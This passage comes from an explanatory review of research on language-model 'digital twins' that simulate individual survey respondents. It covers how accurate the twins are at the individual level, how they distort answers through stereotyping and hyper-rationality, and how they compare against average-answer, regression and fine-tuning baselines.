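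- People judged a doctor's decision to operate more kindly if the patient survived, while the twins approved of it either way.

Although the personas included people's right and wrong answers to 85 questions on cognitive ability, the model did not carry the mistakes over to new problems. The twins' political opinions also differed from people's. About 45% of people supported more deportations, while 74% of twins opposed them. Toubia and colleagues suggest that GPT models may have trouble expressing conservative views on polarised subjects.

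### Private interviews and famous questions

Outsiders cannot rebuild the interview twins, because Park and colleagues have withheld both the transcripts and the twins to protect participants' privacy. People talked about arrests, illness and debt, and removing names does not make such a transcript anonymous. The code is public, and academic researchers can apply for the participants' survey answers and the twins' answers. Others can therefore check the scoring, but they can't test a different model or prompt on the interviews. Three of the researchers co-founded the company Simile, and a fourth holds equity in it. The team collected the data before the company existed but revised the paper afterwards.

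A harder problem is that the language model was very likely trained on text about the test questions, because the GSS has run since 1972 and its questions and results are all over the internet. The model can't have learned the 1,052 participants' answers that way, but it may have learned how Americans usually answer. That would help the demographic twins as much as the others, so it can't explain the 12-point advantage of the twins with both sources.

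A model could also have learned from published GSS results which answers go together. For example, if people who want more spending on the environment tend to support gun permits, the model can use one answer in a persona to predict the other. This is a legitimate way to predict GSS answers, but a company asking about a new product would have no such results. Removing the 27 overlapping questions does not help, because this overlap is between the test and the model's training text.

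Toubia and colleagues' test questions are, if anything, more famous, since many come from textbooks on judgement. Prior knowledge can help or hurt a twin on these questions. A model that has read about the Linda problem may repeat the published result. But when the researchers showed people a high or low number and then asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, people's guesses moved towards that number, while 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. The twins' answers did move towards the number shown when the question was the height of the tallest redwood.

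One remedy is to write new questions, as Peng and colleagues did for the same panel in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). Publishing the data also creates a risk that later models will have been trained on the participants' actual answers. The first results avoid this risk because they used GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released a month before the Twin-2K-500 dataset came out. The risk is much lower for the private interviews.

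## Nineteen new studies put to people and their twins

Between April and June 2025, Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 panel back for 19 further studies, many with previously unpublished questions. They put the same questions to each person's twin and compared the answers. *Science Advances* published the results on 2 September 2026.

The team's 23 researchers work in different areas of social science, and the studies reflect their interests. One study is about sharing false news, and others are about surcharges, luxury goods, online advertising, political donations and algorithms that screen job applicants. Some repeat published experiments, some use designs from unpublished work, and some are entirely new. 1,784 people took part in at least one study, and the average study had about 711 participants. The team recorded 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular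 article or apply for a particular job.

Each twin ran on GPT-4.1 with a persona of about 128,000 characters, made up of the person's answers to the Twin-2K-500 questions. For each study, the researchers added the survey the person had completed, with the answers removed, after the persona. The twin saw the same version of each question as the person had. The researchers told the model to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". The model then filled in the survey, including the consent form.

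The team pre-registered the 19 studies, filing the outcomes and planned analyses before collecting the data. They also pre-registered correlation across people as a measure. They acknowledge that they added individual-level accuracy, the comparisons with simpler personas and the five distortions described below after seeing the results. Patterns found this way are more likely to be due to chance, although the strongest ones here are too consistent for that.

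### Small gains from five hundred answers

| Persona | Individual-level accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only (14 facts) | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means that the twin's answer differs from its person's by about 1.5 points on average. With an empty persona, the difference is about 1.6 points. The survey behind each full persona took people almost two and a half hours, but it brought the twin's answers less than a tenth of a point closer to theirs. The 14 demographic facts account for nearly all of that gain. The 0.002 difference in accuracy between demographics and the full persona is well within what chance would produce.

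The full persona improved the correlation more. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and significantly positive for 97. Its average was 0.197, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. Squaring 0.197 gives 0.039, so differences between twins account for about 4% of the variation between people.

The twins' average answers differed from the people's averages by 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was significant for 105 outcomes. The average answer of eight to ten randomly chosen people would be about as inaccurate.

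The study does not show how consistently people would have answered the new questions a second time. People may answer some of them almost at random, and no twin could do well on those. The comparisons between personas are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

### Better ranking, same accuracy

Full personas raised the correlation by more than a third over demographics but left accuracy unchanged. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example of two people with similar demographics, who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Their demographic twins might both answer 3, while their full-persona twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but the full-persona answers are both one point too high, so they preserve the difference between the two people and show which one feels less in control.

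If the twins get the averages right and their answers are half as spread out as people's, the formula for the average squared miss reduces to 1.25 − r, in units of the variance of the human answers. Raising r from 0.145 to 0.197 lowers the result from 1.105 to 1.053, which makes the typical miss about 2% smaller, or less than four hundredths of a point on a seven-point scale. The gain is smaller still if the richer persona also widens the twins' spread.

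Which measure matters depends on how the twins are used. A campaign trying to contact the fifth of voters most open to a policy can make some use of twins that rank people slightly better than chance. But for predicting whether a particular voter would agree with the policy, a twin is barely more useful than the base model.

### Too close to the model and to the demographic group

Peng and colleagues trace the twins' errors to five distortions. One, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins differ too little from one another. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, significantly so in 140. They report that in one study almost 100% of the twins answered that their father had only completed high school.

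The team also measured how far each twin's answers had moved from those of the base model, which was given an empty persona. With all answers rescaled to 0–1, the twins differed on average by 0.175 from the base model and by 0.252 from the people they were modelled on. Peng and colleagues regard the base model as a first guess that the personal data should revise, and conclude that the data revise it too little.

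Neither result proves that the twins use their information poorly. Some narrowing is expected, since weakly informed twins are most accurate when their answers have a narrow spread. People's own answers also change over time. In Toubia and colleagues' survey, participants who answered the same questions again differed from their earlier answers by 0.183, so most twins would have been unable to achieve a distance of 0.175 or less. The narrow spread matters most to someone who uses twins in place of a human sample, for example to estimate how many customers hold an extreme view.

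The distortion they call stereotyping is a reliance on demographic facts. Twins given full personas were only 0.132 away from twins given demographics alone, closer than they were to twins given an empty persona or to the people. In Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the journal's publisher describes this as answering like an average "woman" instead of an individual one. In the study of surcharges, conservatives favoured regulating prices less than liberals did among both people and twins, but the twins exaggerated liberals' support. In another study, twins choosing which news articles to share gave far more weight than people did to an article's political leaning. Smith found similar exaggeration in Pew's synthetic samples.

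The distance of 0.132 is harder to interpret than these examples. The full persona opens with the demographic facts, so the two twins share part of their prompt and should resemble each other. But 0.132 is about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, so the hundreds of other answers did change the twin's replies, though on average they brought it almost no closer to its person. Some of the change was probably random, since Peng and colleagues ran the twins at a temperature of 0.7. Running the same persona twice and measuring the distance between the two runs would show how much.

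### Uneven fit and slanted opinions

The twins were also more accurate for some groups than others, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. They calculated each participant's accuracy over all the outcomes and used XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict that accuracy from 61 yes-or-no facts drawn from the 14 demographic questions. The model predicted higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues report a curve for each demographic question and no single overall figure.

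They suspect that the base model's training text represents these groups better, which is plausible. The difference between groups could also arise because moderates tend to answer near the middle of a scale, and a twin that also stays there will miss them by less. Better-educated participants may answer more consistently, which would make them easier to predict, as may have happened with race in Park and colleagues' interview study. Separating these explanations from a fault in the model would require repeat answers from the same participants.

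The team looked for ideological bias in 31 pre-registered comparisons of twins and people, with one to four per study. The twins were more likely than people to believe that others are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes to improve health care. They preferred employers with good values over prestigious ones. People disapproved of donors who gave money to both political parties, while twins were more lenient and sometimes approved. Peng and colleagues call these views "pro-human".

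They also describe the twins as "pro-technology". Twins objected less than people did to algorithms that screen job applicants, and saw targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. In a study of ideas for new apps, the researchers told some participants whether a person or a twin had come up with each idea. This led people and twins each to rate the other group's ideas lower.

The two labels fit some of the results poorly. The twins were also more likely than their human counterparts to think that people should take care of themselves, which seems at odds with their support for higher taxes. In the luxury study, attaching a digital certificate to a product raised its value for people but not for the twins, the reverse of what a pro-technology bias would predict. The researchers chose the labels after seeing the data, so another team might have grouped the same findings differently.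 The individual findings are useful whatever their label. An employer who tested a hiring algorithm on twins, for instance, would underestimate how many applicants dislike it.

The twins' privacy answers also matched people's better in aggregate than individually. Peng and colleagues report that twins and people ranked advertising practices from least to most intrusive in nearly the same order, but there was almost no correlation between how strongly a person objected and how strongly their twin did.

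### Too much knowledge

The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality. In the studies of surcharges and recommendation algorithms, the twins tended to get all the factual questions right. Twins were also more likely than people to pick the textbook answer to questions about using numbers at work, and to say that they consider what the platform will recommend next when choosing what to watch. When people and twins were both asked to come up with ideas, judges rated the twins' ideas as more creative, and the twins' ratings varied less.

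As in Toubia and colleagues' tests, the mistakes recorded in the personas did not lead the twins to make the same mistakes as the people they were modelled on, and neither did the instruction about human limitations. To use either, a model would have to work out what a particular person does not know. Most of the time, it seems to have answered from its own knowledge instead.

One study looked for two well-known effects in newly written purchase choices. In an invented example, the school administrator from Ohio is choosing between a $150 chair that reviewers rate 6 out of 10 for comfort and a $240 chair that they rate 9. The shop then adds a $260 chair rated 8, which nobody has a reason to buy because the $240 chair is cheaper and more comfortable. The addition still makes the $240 chair look like a good deal, so more people choose it. This is called the attraction effect. If buyers had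 settled preferences, a new option could take customers from the $240 chair but would not bring it any.

In the compromise effect, the third chair is better and more expensive, say $400 with a rating of 10. The $240 chair is now the middle option, and some people who would have bought the $150 chair buy the $240 one instead.

Peng and colleagues report that people showed the attraction effect but their twins did not, and that neither group showed the compromise effect. In the main text, they cite the twins' lack of both effects as a sign of excess rationality, but only the attraction result supports this, because the twins matched the people on the compromise effect.

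A model that reads prices and ratings as text can easily identify the third chair as worse and leave it out of the comparison, while a person glancing over a page may only notice that one chair beats another. A shop that tested the $260 chair on twins would conclude that it doesn't increase sales of the $240 one. That would be a costly mistake if its customers behave like the people in this study.

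### Famous experiments and unfamiliar ones

Twins did show irrational effects in some studies, mostly where the literature contains a clear prediction. One study tested defaults, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The classic version, about organ donation, comes from *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, a 2003 paper by Eric Johnson, who is also on Peng's team, and Daniel Goldstein. More people agree to be donors if they have to opt out than if they have to opt in. The other version was about a household's electricity plan. Some participants started on a green plan and could leave it, while others started on a different plan and could switch to the green one.

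Peng and colleagues found that the twins showed a strong default effect on the classic question about organ donation and none on the newer one about green energy. The people showed the effect only for green energy. On organ donation, the twins repeated a published result that this group of people did not show.

Peng and colleagues think text about the classic experiment in the base model's training data influenced the answers. They describe the green-energy version as unpublished, but they also cite a 2008 paper on green defaults by Daniel Pichert and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos. Only the wording of the green-energy version was new, so a strict reading is that the twins reproduced the more famous of two known effects.

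The study of false news shows the same thing in more detail. In 2021, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people share fewer false political headlines after being prompted to think about accuracy. Peng's team tried this with 1,003 people and their twins, using 16 entertaining headlines. Eight were real headlines from trustworthy sources, such as a *Wall Street Journal* story about a stolen solid gold toilet, and eight were invented and attributed to less trustworthy sources, such as a Reddit item about rat-sized elephants. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how likely they were to share each one.

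Before this, one group rated the accuracy of unrelated headlines, and another said whether it is important to share only accurate content. Two control groups did neither. In the plain control group, people and twins were about as willing to share false headlines as true ones. The two accuracy tasks should have opened a gap in favour of the true headlines. The gap grew by 0.05 and 0.03 points among people, no more than chance would explain, and by 0.61 and 0.44 points among twins.

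A social media company that relied on the twins would have adopted an accuracy prompt that did nothing for real users. The obvious explanation is that the model remembered the published result. But the accuracy question and the headlines were also part of the same survey text, so the model may have taken the question as a hint about how to answer. One of the 19 studies makes this second explanation less likely. It used three tasks to test whether twins follow a survey's instructions more than people do, for example when asked to consider the other side of an argument or to imagine themselves in a scenario. The twins responded less than people did in all three.

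| Effect tested | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction effect in purchase choices | Yes | No |
| Compromise effect in purchase choices | No | No |
| Default effect, green energy | Yes | No |
| Default effect, organ donation | No | Yes, strong |
| Accuracy questions reduce sharing of false headlines | No | Yes |
| Digital certificate raises the value of a luxury product | Yes | No |
| Writing about gratitude increases gratitude | Yes | Yes, larger |
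| Advertising to one demographic group seems less fair than advertising to everyone | Yes | Yes |

For three of these eight effects, the twins' results matched people's on whether the effect exists. The gratitude study also contains one of the clearer signs that twins reflect individuals. Participants wrote about a recent event, and each twin wrote its own account. The twins had to make up the event because their personas contained survey answers but no diary. Even so, a person's text was significantly more similar to their own twin's than to a randomly chosen twin's.

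Peng and colleagues tested whether users could anticipate the twins' errors by asking 68 people, mainly academics, managers and students, to predict the results of five of the experiments. For both humans and twins, respondents saw the control group's average and estimated the treatment group's. The true effect fell inside the 95% confidence interval of the predictions in all five experiments for humans, but in only two for twins. Users who can't anticipate the twins' errors will find them hard to correct without also running the human study.

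### Other models, temperatures and persona formats

Peng and colleagues checked whether other settings would improve the twins' results. The best result came from keeping GPT-4.1 and lowering its temperature to 0, which raised the correlation from 0.197 to 0.232 and accuracy from 0.748 to 0.752. Removing random variation from the twins' answers should raise the correlation. If randomness was the only difference between the two settings, it made up roughly a quarter of the variation between twins at the default temperature. At a temperature of 0, the full persona was still not significantly more accurate than demographics alone.

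They also gave the full personas to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, but none significantly outperformed GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier surveys did not improve the twins either, and it made the model worse at keeping to the required answer format. Each training example consisted of one person's questions with all the answers hidden, followed by the same text with the answers filled in.

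Centaur, a model trained on ten million choices in psychology experiments, answered more accurately than Llama 3.1 70B, the open model it was built from, but less accurately than GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that Centaur was trained on single questions, while these surveys have many, and that its training never included personas. Adding personal data did improve the correlation for both Centaur and Llama.

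The persona's format mattered little. A summary of about 13,000 characters, a tenth of the full length, gave results very similar to those of the full persona. It turns a person's 44 Big Five answers into lines such as "extraversion 2.125 (26th percentile)". The percentile may make up for some of the lost detail, because the raw answers don't show the model how the person compares with others. The summary is the better choice for a company because it costs much less to send with every question.

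The one pre-registered analysis across all the studies compared subject areas. The correlation was higher for outcomes related to thinking skills and technology use, and for questions about conflict, cooperation and personality. It was lower where one answer is more socially acceptable, probably because the twins tended to choose that answer regardless of the person. It was also lower for political questions, although every persona included the person's party and ideology, and for questions whose wording differed between participants. Changing one detail in a question can also change what a model infers about other details. For example, it may infer from a higher price that a product is better.

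### Reactions, and whether better models will fix it

*Science News* covered the study the day after publication in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026). PSB Insights' *Digital twins, synthetic data, and how to not fool yourself* is a reaction from the research industry, which has reason to hope that synthetic respondents work. The piece calls the study's scope impressive, says the results "cannot be easily dismissed", and takes them as a guide to where synthetic audiences are useful and where they aren't.

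The researchers have a commercial interest in twins. Columbia Technology Ventures' *Digital twin synthetic survey platform for AI-generated panel research* (2026) offers companies a licence for survey software built on twins, with Toubia, Peng and Gui among the inventors. Its listed advantages include shorter surveys and less recruitment of participants. This interest would favour good results for twins, so it gives no reason to doubt the poor ones. The study's tone became more negative over time. Columbia Technology Ventures lists a November 2025 version with a title about the twins' "Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities", and by April 2026 the title was about funhouse mirrors.

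Peng and colleagues argue that their test of GPT-4.1 will stay useful as language models improve, because developers need to know how twins go wrong before they can fix them. They offer the five distortions as a checklist. Better twins would vary as much as people do, be closer to their own person than to a demographic persona, fit all groups equally well, lean in no consistent direction, and make mistakes about as often as people do. Matching human variation conflicts with accuracy as long as the twins carry little information about individuals.

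They also tested whether the personas contain enough information for any model to predict the answers well. For the 106 outcomes with more than 650 participants, they trained XGBoost on some people's full personas and answers to the new question, then predicted the other people's answers. Even with 650 people in the training data, its correlation was below 0.29. The twins, which were given no answers to the new question, matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 people, but only the accuracy of XGBoost trained on about 75.

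This makes the twins look better than the table of scores does, since a researcher with a new question would have to survey 180 people to rank the others as well by conventional means. It also suggests that even a perfect model could not predict much from these personas, though this is less certain. A persona holds hundreds of answers, and 650 people is a small sample for so many possible predictors, so XGBoost may have missed connections that a larger sample or a better method would find.

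In Park and colleagues' study, a newer base model helped rich and demographic personas about equally. If the same happened with these 19 studies, the twins and the empty persona would both score higher, and the gap of 0.014 between them might not change. Anyone can check this, because Peng and colleagues have published their code and the participants' answers, but only the original team can invite the same people back.

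## How much of a twin's accuracy is the average answer

Peng and colleagues' twins had an accuracy of 0.748 when the persona contained hundreds of the person's answers and 0.734 when it was empty, so most of that accuracy did not come from information about the person. To find where it came from, Ahn and colleagues split every human answer into parts and checked which parts the twins predicted. They used public data and mostly predictions that other teams had already released.

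### Splitting one shopper's answers

Suppose the school administrator from Ohio rates three statements from 1 to 7: that she pays more for brands she knows, that she reads reviews before buying, and that she enjoys looking round furniture shops. She answers 6, 6 and 3. Four weeks later she answers 6, 4 and 5. The sample averages are 3, 5 and 4 both times.

The first step is to subtract the average answer to each question. Her first answers deviate from it by +3, +1 and −1.

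The second step separates the stable part of her deviations from the noise. Her later answers deviate by +3, −1 and +1. Averaging these with the deviations in her first answers gives the stable part, which is +3, 0 and 0. The rest of her first deviations (0, +1 and −1) is noise, which could come from a mood, a misread word or a careless click.

The third step splits the stable part in two. Its average is +1, so she tends to answer one point higher than other people whatever the question. Subtracting that average leaves +2, −1 and −1, which are her reactions to these particular questions.

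| | Known brands | Reviews | Furniture shops | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human answer | 3 | 5 | 4 | |
| Her first answer | 6 | 6 | 3 | |
| Her deviation | +3 | +1 | −1 | 11 |
| General tendency | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Reaction to the question | +2 | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| Noise | 0 | +1 | −1 | 2 |

The three parts add up to 11 (3 + 6 + 2), which is the total squared error from predicting the average answer for her each time. Adding her general tendency lowers the error to 8, and adding her reactions to the questions lowers it to 2. No twin can remove the last 2, because that part of her answers did not recur four weeks later.

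Two answers are too few to measure one person's stable part precisely, because their average still contains some noise. Ahn and colleagues therefore fitted a single statistical model to everyone's answers and estimated how large each part is across all participants. The noise in a person's first answer should be unrelated to the noise in their second, so the correlation between people's first and second deviations equals the stable share of the variance.

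### The average answer against the twins

Ahn and colleagues found that the item-mean baseline, which predicts the average answer of the other participants, was more accurate than the language models in all four datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the average answer | Share of the variance in deviations that the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 studies | GPT-4.1, full persona | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.44% |
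| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1 mini, full persona | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.28% |
| 2016 American election survey | GPT-3, backstory | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, 40 studies kept out of training | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, demographics | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.83% |

The scoring rules differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In Twin-2K-500, people's own repeat answers scored 81.6%. The twins reached 89.0% of that figure, and the average answer reached 92.6%. Giving everyone the average answer, which uses no information about the individual, would therefore have beaten the encouraging result that Toubia and colleagues reported.

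Only the first two rows cover digital twins in the full sense. The election data are Argyle and colleagues' silicon sample, which they never presented as a simulation of individuals, and the personas in SocSci210 contain only demographic facts. GPT-3 still has the highest figure in the last column. Nearly all of it comes from two of the four questions, on party identification (18.75%) and political ideology (21.42%), probably because a backstory that mentions one makes the other easy to guess. The figure for patriotism is 0.05%.

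The margins are small: 1.1 points of accuracy is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The baseline also has the advantage of using human answers to the same question. Still, the comparison shows that high accuracy is not evidence that a twin resembles its person.

The twins captured some of the differences between people, even though they lost to the average answer. The 4.44% in the 19 studies nearly vanished in the shuffling test, so it is small but real. It rises to 5.70%, a correlation of about 0.24, if Ahn and colleagues also correct for questions on which the twins as a group answered too high or too low. The twins' spread ratio was 0.63. By the formula for the average squared miss, twins with that correlation and spread do about 9% worse than the average answer. Pulling every twin towards the average until the spread ratio is 0.24 would make them about 6% better than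 the average answer. So the twins differ from one another less than people do, but still more than their correlation with people's answers justifies.

The models were much better at reproducing average answers. Across 133 questions from the 19 studies, the twins' averages correlated with people's at 0.77. The twins were worse at reproducing the shape of the distributions. On some questions, people's answers have a long tail at one end, which the twins often lacked or had at the wrong end. When Ahn and colleagues compressed the human answers into the twins' narrower range, the skewness of each question still correlated with the original at 0.75, compared with 0.40 for the twins' answers.

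### Seventy-seven papers

This could go unnoticed because few researchers had tested for it. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers published since January 2023 that propose, use or test language models as stand-ins for people. They sorted the 52 empirical papers that favoured the idea by the strictest check each contained. Thirty-five compared only averages, and 11 compared whole distributions. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and one of those six simulated organ systems, not opinions. None of the six included the average answer as a baseline.

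The count depends on a strict rule, under which a study that matched a single answer per person, for example, fell into the first group. The reviewers also added some papers by hand after their search and did not grade the 16 critical papers, so the numbers cover how supporters of the method test it, not how the whole field does.

### How much anyone could have predicted

A twin that explains 5% of the variance in deviations might be predicting badly, or the answers might be mostly random. Repeat answers to 49 questions in Twin-2K-500 show how much of the variance is predictable. The correlation between people's first and second deviations was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance is stable and the other 38.8% is noise that no twin could predict. The twins explained 5.28% of the variance, about 9% of the 61.2% maximum, so most of the variance they missed was predictable.

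The stable differences between people are mostly in how they react to specific questions, which accounts for 54.8% of the variance. A general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people accounts for 6.4%.

| | General tendency | Reactions to specific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance in deviations | 6.4% | 54.8% |
| Portion recovered by the person's own earlier answers | 88% | 58% |
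| Portion recovered by the twin | 32% | 10% |

A person's earlier answers do not fully predict their later ones, because the earlier answers also contain noise. The twins, which never saw the earlier answers, recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part of the later ones. They often identified people who give high ratings, but seldom the questions those people would rate unusually high.

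The 61.2% is also uncertain. Some participants may have repeated answers they remembered from four weeks earlier, and others may have misread a question the same way both times. Both would count as stability.

Nobody has asked people the questions from the 19 studies twice, so Ahn and colleagues assumed that the figure of 61.2% applied to them too. On that assumption, the twins recovered 9.0% of the question-specific part. If people answered the new questions less consistently and only 30% of the variance were stable, the same twins would have recovered about 26%. The twins missed most of the individual variation under either assumption, but the figure of a tenth is secure only for Twin-2K-500.

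### Richer personas and an ordinary regression

For the 19 studies, Ahn and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with four amounts of personal information, at a temperature of 0.

| Persona | Variance in deviations explained | From the general tendency | From reactions to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.10% | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Demographics only | 2.19% | 0.00 | 3.11 |
| Summary of the survey answers | 2.50% | 0.83 | 2.46 |
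| Full persona | 4.44% | 1.55 | 4.31 |

The last two columns are percentage points of the same variance, but they come from separate calculations and don't add up to the second column. Each increase in persona detail helped. The full persona explained twice as much variance as demographics did, although individual-level accuracy barely changed. But the gain was about two points, with perhaps 60 available. None of the other models Peng and colleagues tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, got above 3.44% with the full persona.

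Either the personas contain little information about these questions or the model uses that information poorly. To find out how much could be predicted from the records, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, which predicts an answer as a weighted sum of many other answers and keeps the weights small so that chance patterns don't dominate. For each question, they trained it on four fifths of the participants and predicted the answers of the remaining fifth. In the 19 studies, it explained 9.00% of the variance in deviations, while the twins explained 4.44%. In Twin-2K-500, it explained 15.35% and the twins 5.28%.

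The records therefore hold at least two to three times as much information as the twins extracted. The regression was fitted to hundreds of other people's answers to the same question, so it could capture, for instance, how strongly thrift predicts refusing a surcharge. The twins had to guess such connections. The result therefore doesn't show that regression is the better tool for a new question, which is why Ahn and colleagues present it as a reference rather than a competitor.

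Even with that advantage, the regression explained only a quarter of the stable variance in Twin-2K-500. A more flexible method might explain more, though Peng and colleagues' XGBoost models, which could use more complicated patterns, did about as well on the 19 studies. Much of what makes people answer differently may not be in the records.

### Questions close to the persona

The twins' performance depended heavily on the type of question. Ten of the 49 questions in Twin-2K-500 ask whether the participant supports a policy. On those, the twins recovered 13.4 points of variance from people's reactions to specific questions. They recovered 1.5 points on the ten questions that ask participants to estimate how many other people support each policy. On the other 29 questions they recovered only 0.4 points, although people's reactions were almost as stable there as on the policy support questions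 (49.7% of the variance, against 55.7%).

A likely explanation is that a persona records party, ideology and religion, which bear directly on views about deportation or taxes but hardly at all on how someone reacts to the framing of a gamble. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found something similar for whole samples. Its simulated respondents came close on questions that could be answered from general patterns or related answers, and made their largest errors where the answer depended on local conditions, such as how many neighbours someone knows by name.

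This also explains why the interview twins did better. Park and colleagues' newest interview twins beat the most common answer by ten points on the General Social Survey, whose questions are mostly about attitudes and circumstances that the interviews often touched on. The average answer therefore doesn't always beat the twin. It did in Ahn and colleagues' four datasets, which were all public and didn't include Park and colleagues' participants, but there the persona usually had little to do with the question.

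### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Training might capture how an individual differs from the average if a prompt can't. Ahn and colleagues took two digital twins that other teams had fine-tuned on human answers and compared each with the same model before fine-tuning.

| | 19 studies, before | 19 studies, after | Twin-2K-500, before | Twin-2K-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread ratio | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
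| Correlation of average answers with people's | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Points recovered from reactions to questions | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |

In the 19 studies, fine-tuning made the twins' answers vary almost as much as people's. That would look like a success to a researcher who checked only the spread, but the variation largely didn't match the differences between the real participants.

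The training method may partly explain the poor fine-tuning results. Peng and colleagues' training examples hid all of a person's answers, so the model had to start each survey knowing nothing about the respondent. This teaches a model to produce a plausible person, which is a different skill from using a persona. Toubia and colleagues trained on only 500 people. These results are evidence against two particular attempts and don't rule out fine-tuning in general.

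SocSci210 is a much larger attempt. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, assembled it from 210 American experiments with 2.9 million answers by about 400,000 people. They trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. The distribution of their best model's answers was 26% closer to the distribution of people's answers than its base model's was, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. They argue that distributions matter more than individual answers for experiments because researchers compare groups.

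Ahn and colleagues tested whether those models had learned about individuals. The version trained to reproduce answers explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations on the studies it had trained on, but 0.73% on new ones. A second version, trained to prefer the real answer over a different one, fell from 3.65% to 1.83%. GPT-4o mini, with no such training, explained 1.50% and 1.77% respectively. The fine-tuned models had learned how particular kinds of people answered particular questions, and this did not transfer to new studies. The personas contained only demographic facts, which left little that could transfer.

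Fine-tuning narrowed the spread of answers in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), which used 10,000 World Values Survey answers from people in 12 countries and personas of about 60 words. Always giving the most common answer to a question scored 52.6%, level with GPT-4o. Fine-tuning an open 70-billion-parameter model on answers to other questions raised its score from 49.7% to 57.9% and lowered its spread ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. For Nigeria the ratio was 0.11. Giving the most common answer in each country would have scored 63.2%, although the most common answers were calculated from the same data used for testing. The training seems to have moved the model towards the typical answer, the opposite of what fine-tuning did in the 19 studies. Ziaei trained the 70-billion-parameter model on pairs of contrasting answers with a persona attached, and this difference in method may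 explain the different result.

The most promising approach is to train on each person's own answers. In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a model on everyone's answers to a survey, then trained a small set of extra weights for each respondent on that person's answers, typically 20 to 40 of them. Built on Llama 2, this method beat the best shared fine-tuning on all five survey datasets, by 0.6 to 6.1 percentage points. It also beat GPT-5 with a profile in the prompt on four of the five, but GPT-5 was well ahead on the General Social Survey, at 46.9% against 39.7%. Like the regression, the method must first learn from other respondents to the same survey, and Li and colleagues don't list the most common answer among their baselines. Still, the method's advantage over shared training is what we would expect if a person's own answers contain information that the average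 doesn't.

### The same result in other data

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions, some with the same data. Wang and colleagues, who worked out how many respondents a set of twins could save, re-analysed 12 two-group experiments from Twin-2K-500. They subtracted each group's average, then correlated the twins' answers with people's. The median correlation was 0.028. In the framing experiment, the effect was similar for people (0.76 standard deviations) and twins (0.94), but the correlation was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the twins' effect was in the opposite direction from people's. The correlations are probably so low because none of the 12 experiments was the policy task.

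Independent studies have found similar results. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that giving models information about the participant did not improve predictions for individuals in Psych-201. This collection of behavioural experiments is 3.5 times the size of its predecessor, which was used to train Centaur. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's Big Five scores from their writing. Most predictions stayed near the population average or the model's estimate of that average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

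In one example from *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 30 people answered a question with an average of 2.07. Eight chose 1, thirteen chose 2, eight chose 3 and one chose 4. One model, run 20 times per persona, answered 2 in 552 of 560 runs. Its average of 1.99 was close to the human average, but its answers did not distinguish the respondents from one another.

In the largest independent test, Suchecki and Florès estimated the average answer of people matching each of their 14,000 European profiles. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at 0.59 with that average and at 0.28 with the actual person's answers. The figures for GPT-5 mini were 0.55 and 0.26. Real people's answers correlated at only 0.44 with the average for their own profile. That is roughly the highest correlation any prediction from these personas could reach, so 0.28 is a better result than it first appears.

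These models exaggerated the differences between profiles rather than giving everyone the national average. The persona explained 19% of the variance in people's answers, but the variance it produced in Gemini's answers was equal to 62% of the human variance. Rerunning the same persona did not recover the differences between individuals either, since the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among real people that their profiles leave unexplained.

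## Which personal information improves a twin

Ordinary regression extracted two to three times as much information from the Twin-2K-500 records as the twins did, so adding data to a persona doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Several research teams have tested what helps by varying which facts about a person go into the prompt, how many, and in what form.

### Demographic facts alone

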